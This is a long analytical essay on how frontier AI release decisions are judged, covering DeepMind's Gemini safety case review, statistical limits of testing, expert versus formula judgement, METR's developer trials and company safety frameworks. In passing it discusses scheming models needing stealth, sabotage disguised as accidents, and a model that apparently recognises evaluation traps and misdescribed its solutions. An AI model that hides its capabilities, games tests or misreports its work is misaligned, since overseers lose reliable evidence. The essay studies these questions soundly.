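The reviewers themselves had to use holistic judgement, one claim at a time, to decide what DeepMind's tests proved. They thought the stealth tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini lacked the stealth of top humans on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. They reached the same two verdicts about situational awareness. Two of them tried to express the strength of the evidence in numbers, much like the likelihood ratios in the worked example about five tests. The exercise helped them look at the evidence from several sides, but they did not find the resulting numbers useful. The team kept to words such as "moderate" and "weak" because the inputs were so subjective and the tests overlapped.

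DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the case. Elsewhere it had described severe harms as incidents that significantly harm humanity, and had said that society should decide which harms qualify. The reviewers couldn't assess the claim without a definition, so they set their own threshold of a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Someone else could reasonably have chosen a lower one. In older industries, standards often settle part of this question. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, point out that standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how much safety work a given level of risk requires, whereas frontier developers must decide for themselves.

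Even the older industries still rely on judgement. Under UK safety regulation, whoever is responsible for a risk must make it as low as reasonably practicable, which means they may stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Feakins and colleagues recommend this principle for AI partly because the usual calculation, probability multiplied by severity, breaks down if the harm is human extinction. If the severity is effectively infinite, no probability above zero would be acceptable. The "grossly disproportionate" test avoids that result, but someone has to weigh the effort against the improvement.

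DeepMind also listed what it called important objections to its own case, but said the case would still hold in the near future. It did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable. Someone at DeepMind had evidently thought about this and reached a view, but the reviewers had no access to the reasons, so they could not assess the remaining risk or how much confidence the case deserved. They also could not tell whether the tested model had the same tools and memory as the one employees would use, or how many of Google's roughly 185,000 employees "internal deployment" included.

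Some of the reviewers' criticism is harsher than DeepMind deserves. They held the safety case to the standard for a decision without establishing whether the company had used it to make one or had written it as research. Several complaints concern departures from the notation of Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases that one of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, helped to create. A fault such as a missing box in a diagram is much less serious than an undefined main term. The reviewers also praised DeepMind for being unusually explicit and said the gaps reflected the state of the whole field.

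### How far testing can go

A developer might hope to replace some of these judgements with a very large number of tests. Suppose that a model fails with an unknown probability p each time someone uses it, and that evaluators run n independent trials, representative of real use, without seeing a failure. The probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which that probability drops to 5 per cent:

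(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. So 300 clean trials show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a hundred. To show that it is below one in a million takes about three million.

A large company could run three million automated prompts, but they might not be representative, because an attacker looks for the unusual prompt that works and then reuses it. A failure rate of one in a million might also be too high, since a service that handles 100 million conversations a day would still produce 100 failures daily. Some targets apply to years of operation, not to conversations. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a less than one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people. Demonstrating this would take 30 million years of uneventful operation.

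Software engineers met this problem long before large language models existed. Aviation authorities wanted critical aircraft systems to suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how anyone could know that a system met the requirement. They answered with Bayes' rule. For an observer who starts with no opinion and sees a system run for t₀ hours without failing, they calculated that

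probability of running another t hours without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a clean record gives the observer only an even chance that the system will last as long again. Even odds of surviving a billion more hours would require a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. An observer who starts with a strong belief in the system's reliability needs less testing. But if engineers can test for only 1,000 hours and want even odds of surviving a million, they must more or less believe the system will last that long before they start, and the test adds almost nothing.

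The belief therefore has to come from somewhere other than the test, such as the developer's history. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer had no prior view of it, the expected probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a company with ten safe releases, that is 11/12, or about 92 per cent. The remaining 1/12 chance of failure is far above one in a million, and even this estimate assumes that the eleventh model resembles the previous ten in every way that matters. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no measure of similarity between pieces of software that could support such an assumption. It looks even weaker for frontier models, since developers build each one to do things that the last one could not. Mathematical proofs are limited in a different way, because they apply to a formal description of a system, which may not match the system or the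 world it runs in. Combining these kinds of evidence helps, but Littlewood and Strigini expected the gain to be modest.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found their message still valid, although cheaper computing had made much longer simulated tests possible. With longer tests, more of the doubt is about the simulator and the program that marks the results. An AI developer who has another model grade three million transcripts has the same problem. They also said that, contrary to what some readers supposed, they had never set a fixed limit for all software, since the limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it. Where the evidence can't support the requirement, they wanted people to debate openly whether to accept a higher risk, at least at first, instead of stretching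 the evidence to fit.

### Putting a figure on confidence

Another way to make the judgements more rigorous is to assign a probability to each claim and calculate how confident anyone should be in the conclusion. In a 2025 paper, Barrett and colleagues tried this on the small part of Goemans and colleagues' template that covers novel cyberattacks. Two of the claims in that part are that monitoring will detect every novel attack within one day, and that the company will take the model offline within a day of learning that it is no longer safe.

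For independent claims, the confidences multiply, as in the earlier example of ten sub-claims. If the claims might be linked, a more cautious method is to add up the doubts and subtract the total from one, which gives the lowest confidence consistent with the figures. The paper uses illustrative confidences of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 for three claims. Multiplying them gives 0.43, while the cautious method gives a minimum of 0.30. Any doubt about the side-claims that connect them would lower both results. To be 95 per cent confident in a fragment with seven parts, an expert would need to be 99.3 per cent confident in each.

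It is hard to see how she could be that confident. Putting 99.3 per cent on the promise to take the model offline means expecting companies to break only about one such promise in 140. Executives would lose a great deal of money by keeping their word, and no test of the model can show whether they will. The calculation applies to arguments in which every part is essential, and several separate arguments for the same conclusion could justify more confidence. But as the paper warns, a whole safety case is much larger than this fragment, so the difficulty will probably grow.

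The paper also runs into a problem that is close to circular. The template relies on monitoring for novel attacks because nobody can test for an attack they haven't thought of. If there is doubt about the monitoring, Assurance 2.0 requires an assessment of the remaining risk, and experts would then have to estimate the likelihood and severity of those same unimagined attacks. They can give figures if pressed, but the figures would be no better founded than their general sense of the danger. As an experiment, the paper replaced the human experts with fifty copies of a small OpenAI model, which shared forty specialist roles. This makes the figures easier to reproduce, but somebody still has to write the prompts, choose the specialists and set how much their answers vary.

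### Safety on paper

People can also complete every part of a safety case without using much judgement. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the aircraft not long before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some thirty years, and so had treated the safety case as paperwork. He found that a careful case would have exposed the fire risk, which had been present in the design for decades. The document had the form of an argument, but the belief that the aircraft was safe rested on its flying record, the kind of evidence that Littlewood and Strigini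 had shown to be weak.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, worries that AI researchers asked to argue that a model is safe will similarly start to think like advocates. He would rather have them collect evidence of risk. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case consists largely of such evidence, gathered from the start of development, and that his complaint applies to the version AI researchers have devised. A case begun the week before release does invite advocacy, but the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case worked in one of the industries that Feakins and colleagues hold up as a model, had its methods available, and still did what Greenblatt fears.

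The 2025 paper on confidence accepts that people who write safety cases will be biased. It proposes that they argue for safety as strongly as they can, like a defence lawyer, while a separate group tries to defeat their arguments. The paper cites an outside review of a missile defence system that discovered a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. The comparison with a court is a little generous, though, because a prosecutor can demand documents, whereas DeepMind's reviewers did not have any hazard analysis or description of the oversight arrangements that DeepMind may have had.

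Researchers who work on safety cases disagree about how much effort the cases deserve. Joshua Clymer, who helped introduce safety cases to AI, thinks they mainly benefit the people who write them. Thinking about cases led him to take seriously the failures that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to happen in use. He also thinks publishing a case currently takes more work than it is worth. Greenblatt doubts that a company unable to make a strong case would slow down on its own, so he would put more effort into getting companies to report risks openly. Clymer and Greenblatt expect writing a case to have opposite effects on the writer's thinking, and there is little evidence to show which effect is more common.

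More recently, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a good safety case used to be a sign that somebody understood the system, since nobody could have written it otherwise, but that this is no longer true if an AI tool drafted it under a tight deadline. They therefore want the decision-maker to write a statement claiming that she understands enough to decide, and to support that claim. She should be able to explain the safety argument in her own words, predict how it would change if a piece of evidence failed, and raise plausible objections to it. She should also state which parts she could reconstruct herself, which she takes on trust and why, and what she doesn't understand, including whether her decision depends on it.

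She also records any unease she feels about a case that seems adequate, and she has to look for the cause, perhaps an awkward fact that someone has played down. If she is still uneasy after looking, the unease goes into the case as a defeater. This seems a sensible use of the tacit knowledge that Newman and Polanyi described. The feeling doesn't count as evidence of danger, but nobody can dismiss it just because she can't yet explain it.

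Four people tried the method for twelve weeks, playing roles at an imaginary robotics company that wanted to use a coding assistant built on Gemini 2.5. They set out to justify deploying it, found that they could not, and decided instead to invest in more safeguards and evidence. DeepMind's case gave them little help because it addressed severe harm, which the earlier reviewers had taken to mean losses of more than $1 billion, while the imaginary company had set its limit at $10 million. The team devised tests of the decision-maker's understanding, but nobody took them. The trial therefore showed that people can apply the method and may change their minds as a result, but not that they make better decisions. It also left open what a chief executive should do when she has to trust a chain of people, from the technology chief to the head of research to the safety engineers.

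Barrett was lead author of the 2025 paper, the DeepMind review and this study, and Bloomfield worked on the last two. The three papers agree on much, but like tests with a common cause, they should not count as independent.

### Showing a stranger where to push

The best argument for writing a safety case anyway is that reviewers can check the evidence for its claims, as they did with DeepMind's. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm, because humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause it. It said that threat modelling and examples supported the claim about humans. When the reviewers looked for the examples, they found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight had stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company.

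Because DeepMind had stated the claim separately, they could search for cases that contradicted it, where serious damage occurred without any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed bad code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

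DeepMind could point out that Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. It could add that both incidents were accidents, and that someone who intends harm has more to hide than someone who blunders. A scheming model could disguise sabotage as a blunder. This would take some stealth, but the CrowdStrike incident suggests that it might take less than DeepMind assumed. DeepMind could respond by describing in detail how it reviews code changes, by testing whether Gemini can get a harmful change through that review, or by narrowing the claim.

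If DeepMind had only announced that its experts had weighed everything and thought the model safe, outsiders could have questioned the experts' competence or motives, but they would have had no particular step to examine. As it was, six people working part-time found a weak premise and explained what was wrong with it, and a reader who has never met either side can follow the dispute.

Breaking the judgement into steps can also let experts judge things they have experience with. No one has overseen thousands of frontier releases, but many engineers have reviewed thousands of code changes and know how a bad one gets through. A company can ask them about the step that depends on code review and give their answer more weight than their opinion of the whole release. But it has no group with as much practice at judging whether the safety case has left out a step.

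## When are experts' overall judgements reliable?

Practice doesn't always improve people's judgement. Since the 1950s, psychologists have measured how accurately experts weigh a body of evidence as a whole, usually by comparing them with a fixed rule applied to the same evidence. In most of these comparisons, the rule has been at least as accurate as the experts.

### Experts against rules

The psychologist Paul Meehl made this kind of comparison famous with a book in 1954. He reviewed about 20 studies in which human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical formulas had predicted the same outcomes, from academic success to violence. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, yet were more accurate in almost every case.

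*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled a much larger set of studies on human health and behaviour and found the rules about 10 per cent more accurate than the experts on average. By Kahneman and Klein's count, the rules did better in 63 of the 136 studies, the experts did better in 8, and the other 65, about half, showed no difference.

Hiring and college admissions resemble a release decision more closely, because assessors have to turn test scores, interviews and records into one verdict. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples from 17 studies that compared assessors' predictions with those made by rules. The table gives the average correlation between the predictions and how people later did, where 0 means worthless predictions and 1 means perfect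 ones.

| Outcome | Rule | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| College grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results, such as finishing a degree | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The rules predicted job performance more than 50 per cent better than the experts did, even though the experts knew the jobs and organisations and, in many of the studies, had more information about the candidates than the rules used. Some of the rules that outperformed the experts simply averaged the scores with equal weights.

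The gap nearly disappears in the last row, where the experts' figure comes from only 161 students. It also disappears for two of the five outcomes under the strictest estimate of how well the rules would work on new people. In one sample, teachers' ratings of 38 students beat the rule by 0.74 to 0.54, though with so few students that could be luck. A rule can also beat the experts and still be far too weak for a high-stakes decision. The rules' correlation of 0.44 with job performance accounts for about 19 per cent of the variation in it, compared with 8 per cent for the experts' 0.28.

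Experts do worse than simple formulas largely because they are inconsistent. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He estimated how much weight each clinician seemed to give each of the test's 11 scales, then used those weights as a formula to judge new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on. It used the same weights every time, whereas the clinician varied them from patient to patient, and on balance the variations made her less accurate. Kuncel and colleagues report that across this research, whatever experts add beyond a simple formula is usually close to zero. This is a problem for defenders of holistic judgement, because its main attraction is the freedom to treat each case differently.

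Kuncel and colleagues conclude that people are good at gathering information but bad at combining it. A company could therefore have its experts rate each piece of evidence separately, then combine the ratings with a formula fixed in advance. Two objections are that there are too few frontier releases to fit a formula and that the models change too fast for it to stay valid. Kuncel and colleagues have answered both objections for hiring. When there are few cases, they would take the weights from published research or ask several experts to set them. When conditions change, they argue, a formula keeps most of its predictive power unless a good sign suddenly becomes a bad one, which they say nobody has ever observed.

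Something close to that may already have happened with frontier models. Fable 5.2 seems to recognise when a test is a trap. If a model can do this, passing every test could be more worrying than failing a few, but a formula that adds a point for each pass would still give the perfect record a higher score.

There would also be no outcome data on which to base the formula. Kuncel and colleagues could tell which method predicted better only because someone had recorded how the employees and students later did. Kahneman and Klein list what a good rule requires: confidence in the list of variables, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the effort, and conditions that are unlikely to change. Frontier releases clearly meet only the fourth requirement. The research therefore doesn't show that a formula would outperform a release panel, but it does give reason to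 expect that a panel will be inconsistent, for example by excusing a result in one model that it held against another.

### Two conditions for trusting intuition

Gary Klein, who had spent much of his career studying experts whose intuitions worked, wrote a paper with Daniel Kahneman, who had often studied people whose intuitions failed. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Kahneman's scepticism went back to his time in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he was getting to know each one. Even after results from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, he felt this just as strongly with the next candidate.

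Both men accept Herbert Simon's view that intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings a stored pattern to mind. On this view, an expert's intuition can be trusted only if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable signs of what will happen, and the expert has had the chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick and unambiguous feedback. Outcomes can still be uncertain. Poker involves a lot of luck, but good bets win more often over time, so players can learn to recognise them.

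Professions differ greatly in how well they meet these conditions. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who found real skill among livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. He connected the difference to how predictable the outcomes were, how much experience people got and how good their feedback was. He also noticed that experts do better when what they judge stays the same, but frontier models change.

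Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. An auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think most professionals have it. It makes people overconfident, because someone who is right about one kind of question every day can feel just as sure about a related kind. Introspection doesn't help much, because people's confidence depends largely on how well their information fits together. Flimsy, repetitive evidence, such as twenty passes on tests with the same hidden flaw, can therefore make them very sure.

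### What experienced people notice

Klein's research is the best defence of expert judgement. In the 1980s he and his colleagues studied commanders of firefighting crews, who have no time to list their options and compare them. The commanders usually considered only one option, although the researchers had expected them to weigh up two. They recognised the kind of fire, imagined carrying out the first plan that came to mind, and changed it if they foresaw a problem. They turned to another plan only if they couldn't fix the first. The method worked because they had been fighting fires for more than a decade.

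A later study looked at nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't describe how they knew. Researchers took them through particular incidents and identified a range of signs. Some of these had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, so nobody could have put them into a formula beforehand. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and wrote a training programme for new staff.

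This seems to contradict the finding that experts add almost nothing to a simple rule, but the strength of the signs may explain the difference. Kahneman and Klein point out that the tasks on which rules beat experts are generally noisy or very complex, so the available signs are weak, and a formula does better because it uses them consistently. The studies contain no clear case of clinicians missing a strong sign that the formula used. A sick baby gives fairly strong signs to someone who has seen many sick babies.

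In a release decision, an expert's most valuable overall judgement is that something looks wrong. For example, peralice read Fable 5.2's work closely and reported misdescribed solutions, which no rule required anyone to look for, and other people could then check the claim. Such warnings are worth following up even if they are often wrong, since a false alarm may waste only a few days.

A feeling that everything is fine deserves less weight. The nurse who sees no warning signs knows what they look like, but an expert on frontier models has never seen one go on to cause a catastrophe, so she can't know which signs it would have given. Her position is closer to that of a fire commander in a skyscraper whose heat shielding has been unexpectedly damaged, Kahneman and Klein's example of a situation that even experienced firefighters have had no chance to learn.

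### What releases teach the people who approve them

Frontier releases meet the two conditions badly where the stakes are highest. There are few of them, and major harms should be rare, so even a poor judge may go years without a visible mistake. Suppose that a careful expert approves models that each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and a careless one approves models that each have a 5 per cent chance. After 20 releases, the probability of a clean record is

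careful: 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82  careless: 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, so 20 releases without a disaster multiply the odds that the expert is careful by only that much. A hundred such releases would multiply the odds by about 60. Unlike a harbour pilot, who can guide a hundred ships in a reasonable time, a release expert can't assess a hundred new frontier models.

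Harms can also be slow to appear and hard to trace. If a model helps someone design a weapon, the people who approved the release may find out years later or never. They also never learn whether the models they hold back would have been harmless.

Misleading feedback is worse than none. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his own predictions come true. A release panel could instead be misled by a lack of reports. If the company's monitoring can't detect a certain kind of misuse, the panel will receive no reports of it and will take their absence as proof that its decision was right.

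However, some of the feedback is excellent. When a red team tries to get a model to give dangerous instructions despite its safeguards, it can see at once whether an attack worked. After a public release, thousands of people try the same thing, and some publish their methods. A specialist may see hundreds of successful attacks in a year, on several models, and learn which kinds of safeguard tend to fail. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because it may only mean that the attacker wasn't good enough. People with a working method may also keep it to themselves, but the feedback is still closer to what chess players get than to what stock market forecasters get.

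### When developers judged AI's effect on their own work

In early 2025, METR tested how well 16 experienced open-source developers judge AI from using it. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, most of them an hour or two long, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI.

METR (2026) reports a trial in which developers believed that AI had made them 20 per cent faster, but their tasks took 19 per cent longer when they could use it (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). Outside experts who forecast the result also greatly overestimated how much AI would help.

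Sixteen people is a small sample, and the true slowdown could have been slight. But the direction of the mistake is striking, because these developers knew their projects well and had just done the work themselves. They got quick feedback on whether their code ran, but none on how long the same task would have taken without AI, which they had to estimate. Experts assessing a release are in a similar position when they say a safeguard has prevented misuse, since they don't see what would have happened without it.

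METR began the second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. It collected data on more than 800 tasks.

| Trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

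Both of the later intervals include zero effect, and METR considers the data unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI. Others let an AI agent work on one task while they did something else, which made their hours hard to count. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than the figures show, because the missing people and tasks are likely to be those that AI helps most.

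METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) goes further and says that the new data suggest a material speed-up. That may well be right, but METR's belief in a bigger gain rests partly on conversations with participants, and the first trial showed how unreliable participants' impressions can be. A real speed-up in 2026 would also not show that the developers were right in 2025, only that better tools had since brought the actual speed-up closer to what they already believed.

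The developers may still have been able to tell to some extent which tasks AI would help with, even if they misjudged by how much. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the second trial and estimated a speed-up of 6 per cent overall but 12 per cent on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If this result holds up and release decisions follow a similar pattern, experts would be more useful for ranking risks than for estimating their size. One reanalysis of unreliable data is weak evidence for that, but the idea would be easy to test.

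METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 about how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported gain in value was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR suspects that people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important. Respondents' answers were broadly consistent with one another, but they could still be wrong. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two questions. It could see public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

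METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew about the 2025 result, and METR leans weakly towards thinking this made their answers more accurate, though they may have overcorrected or may do different work. METR recommends that AI companies survey managers or productivity researchers rather than the people doing the work. This matters for release decisions because Anthropic has reported surveys of its own staff in its system cards.

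### When experts forecast AI progress

Release decisions also depend on how capable a model will become after its release. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested experts' predictions of AI progress over a longer period. Between June and October 2022, it asked 169 people to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and rewarded accuracy and persuasive argument. Some were specialists in these subjects and others were superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate prediction. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the short-term questions were known, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall.

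The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored significantly higher than the participants had expected on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (many academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The superforecasters underestimated AI progress most. Their excellent general records did not carry over to a field that was changing unusually fast.

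Those forecasts covered about three years of progress across the whole industry, but a release decision may depend on how much one model will improve in one year. Even so, underestimating progress, as those forecasts did, is the dangerous mistake for any safety argument that relies on a model's inability to do something. If experts underestimate the year of improvement that Buhl and colleagues' sketch allows for, the safety case will stop being valid before the year is over.

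The developers in METR's study made the opposite mistake and overestimated how much AI was helping them. Both results can be true, because a model can score very well on a benchmark and still slow down a developer working on a large project she knows thoroughly. But they rule out a simple correction, such as always assuming that experts underestimate AI.

### Which parts of a release judgement to trust

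It therefore makes more sense to ask how reliable experts are on each part of a release decision than whether they are reliable in general. Nobody has measured this for actual releases, so the ratings below are inferences from Kahneman and Klein's two conditions and from the evidence on AI.

| Question | Feedback that experts receive | Likely reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Can a known type of attack get past this safeguard? | Quick and clear when an attack succeeds | High for "yes", moderate for "no" |
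| Did the testers draw out the model's full ability? | Later improvements show what the testers missed | Moderate |
| Would the model give real attackers serious help? | Sparse, because attackers hide what they do | Low to moderate |
| How much more capable will the model be in a year? | Clear, but a year late | Low, with a record of underestimating progress |
| How likely is the release to cause a catastrophe? | Almost none | Low |

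The judgements in the second row could improve with effort. Each time someone finds a way to get better performance from an old model, the people who tested it can compare the new score with their original estimate of its limit. After a dozen comparisons, they would have some idea of how far their estimates tend to fall short. The judgements in the fourth row could improve in the same way, though more slowly. There is no acceptable way to improve those in the last row, because the only clear feedback would be a catastrophe.

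An overall verdict that a model is safe enough depends on all five answers, so it is only as reliable as the least reliable answer that matters. The first row matters a great deal if the model's safety depends on blocking attacks, but hardly at all if the model is harmless even without safeguards. When safety does depend on blocking attacks, the expert must also judge how much damage successful attacks will do, and she has had much less practice at that. Her success with the first row's question may also make her too confident in her estimate of the damage.

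Kahneman and Klein both support the premortem, which might draw out some of the doubts. The members of a team imagine that their plan has already failed disastrously, and each takes two minutes to write down why. Then they read out their reasons in turn, starting with the leader. This gives people permission to voice objections they might otherwise keep quiet as the organisation commits itself to the plan. A release panel could do it in an afternoon. The panel would use its experience to notice what might be wrong, which seems to be what experience is best for, but the exercise wouldn't show how likely any of those failures was.

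## What do company rules and the law leave to judgement?

Company rules and the law leave the decision to release a frontier model to the judgement of the developer's leaders. The rules mostly specify who decides, what they must read first and, in a few places, what they must do when the evidence is unclear. METR introduced the idea of such company policies in 2023 and has since counted twelve companies that have one.

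Of those companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind matter most here. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its own policy for severe risks, and its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 explains how it meets Californian and European law. OpenAI (2026) said when it published the newer document that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3 in February 2026, and the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework dates from September 2025.

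### Who can approve a release

OpenAI describes its procedure in the most detail. Before a release, staff run automated tests, having decided in advance which scores would suggest danger. They put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders. The group can find that the model has crossed a capability threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for a closer study, such as laboratory experiments or work by outside experts. Under the Preparedness Framework, the finding reflects both the scores and "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how robust the test methods were.

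OpenAI's written procedure includes holistic judgement. The group could distrust a low score because the testers had not drawn out the model's full capabilities, or dismiss a high one because it thought the test was flawed.

If the model has High capability, staff must also write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the release could lead to severe harm, match each one to safeguards, present evidence that the safeguards work, and assess the remaining risk. This covers much of what a safety case contains. To show that misuse is under control, for example, they can argue that users cannot get dangerous help out of the model, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people will have access. They need at least one of these claims for every plausible known route to severe harm. But they don't have to argue that their list of routes is long enough, or answer the best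 objections to their evidence. A Safeguards Report can therefore meet OpenAI's requirements and still be an incomplete safety case.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends release if it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It doesn't define "sufficiently", so two members could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether to recommend its release.

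The recommendation then goes to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, who makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The chief executive also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". A chief executive who judged the safeguards sufficient could therefore release a model against the group's unanimous advice without breaking the framework, though the board could reverse the decision.

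The Frontier Governance Framework keeps these decision-makers but covers much smaller disasters. It applies to risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion would count as a catastrophe under this framework but fall far short of severe harm under the other. OpenAI also commits to recording why it finds a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would fail. For some risks, it has few settled thresholds on which to base the justification. It has set no capability levels for harmful manipulation, and it calls most of its levels for loss of control exploratory.

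At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to deploy a model. Version 3 of the company's policy centres on a public Risk Report, which Anthropic issues every three to six months and in some circumstances must send to outside reviewers. At Google DeepMind, once a model reaches a threshold called a critical capability level, the company's internal governance body must judge a safety case adequate before the model is released to outside users.

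DeepMind is the only one of the three that makes something called a safety case a formal condition of release. The condition applies only to the capability that has reached the critical level, and DeepMind judges whether the case is adequate. In the outside review of its Gemini safety case, the reviewers had to supply their own definition of severe harm, which shows how much the condition can leave undecided.

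| Framework | Decider | Adviser | Required document | Standard | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Chief executive or designee | Safety Advisory Group | Capabilities Report, plus a Safeguards Report from High capability upwards | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Board may reverse |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | The same | The same, with outside experts where available | Model Report and a written justification | Remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin | The same; in the EU, the Irish subsidiary's board oversees risk |
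| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal safety staff, with outside reviewers in some cases | Risk Report | An argument that the overall risk is acceptable | Oversight by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3 | Internal governance body | Internal safety staff | Safety case for each critical level reached | The body finds the safety case adequate | None stated |

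OpenAI also allows itself to require fewer safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the competitor. The announcement is a real check because outsiders can dispute the reasons. But under this clause, OpenAI judges how much danger its model adds to a world that already contains the competitor's, rather than whether its model is safe. The total risk could rise a lot even if several companies each correctly judged that they were adding only a little.

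### When the evidence is inconclusive

A framework needs a default for when nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous. Developers can treat the model as dangerous unless they can rule that out, or as safe unless someone shows otherwise.

Suppose a company sets its threshold at solving 40 per cent of a set of 180 hacking puzzles, and the model solves 65, or 36 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 29 to 43 per cent. A company that has to rule out danger must treat the model as over the threshold, because the interval includes 40, while a company that waits for proof of danger can treat it as under. In this example, the two defaults give opposite answers for every score from 60 to 85 puzzles. Using more puzzles would narrow that range, but it would not resolve doubts about whether the testers had drawn out the model's full ability.

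According to its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI has used the cautious default in practice, treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported a recent instance, in which the company paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, although it had not yet classified the model as Critical.

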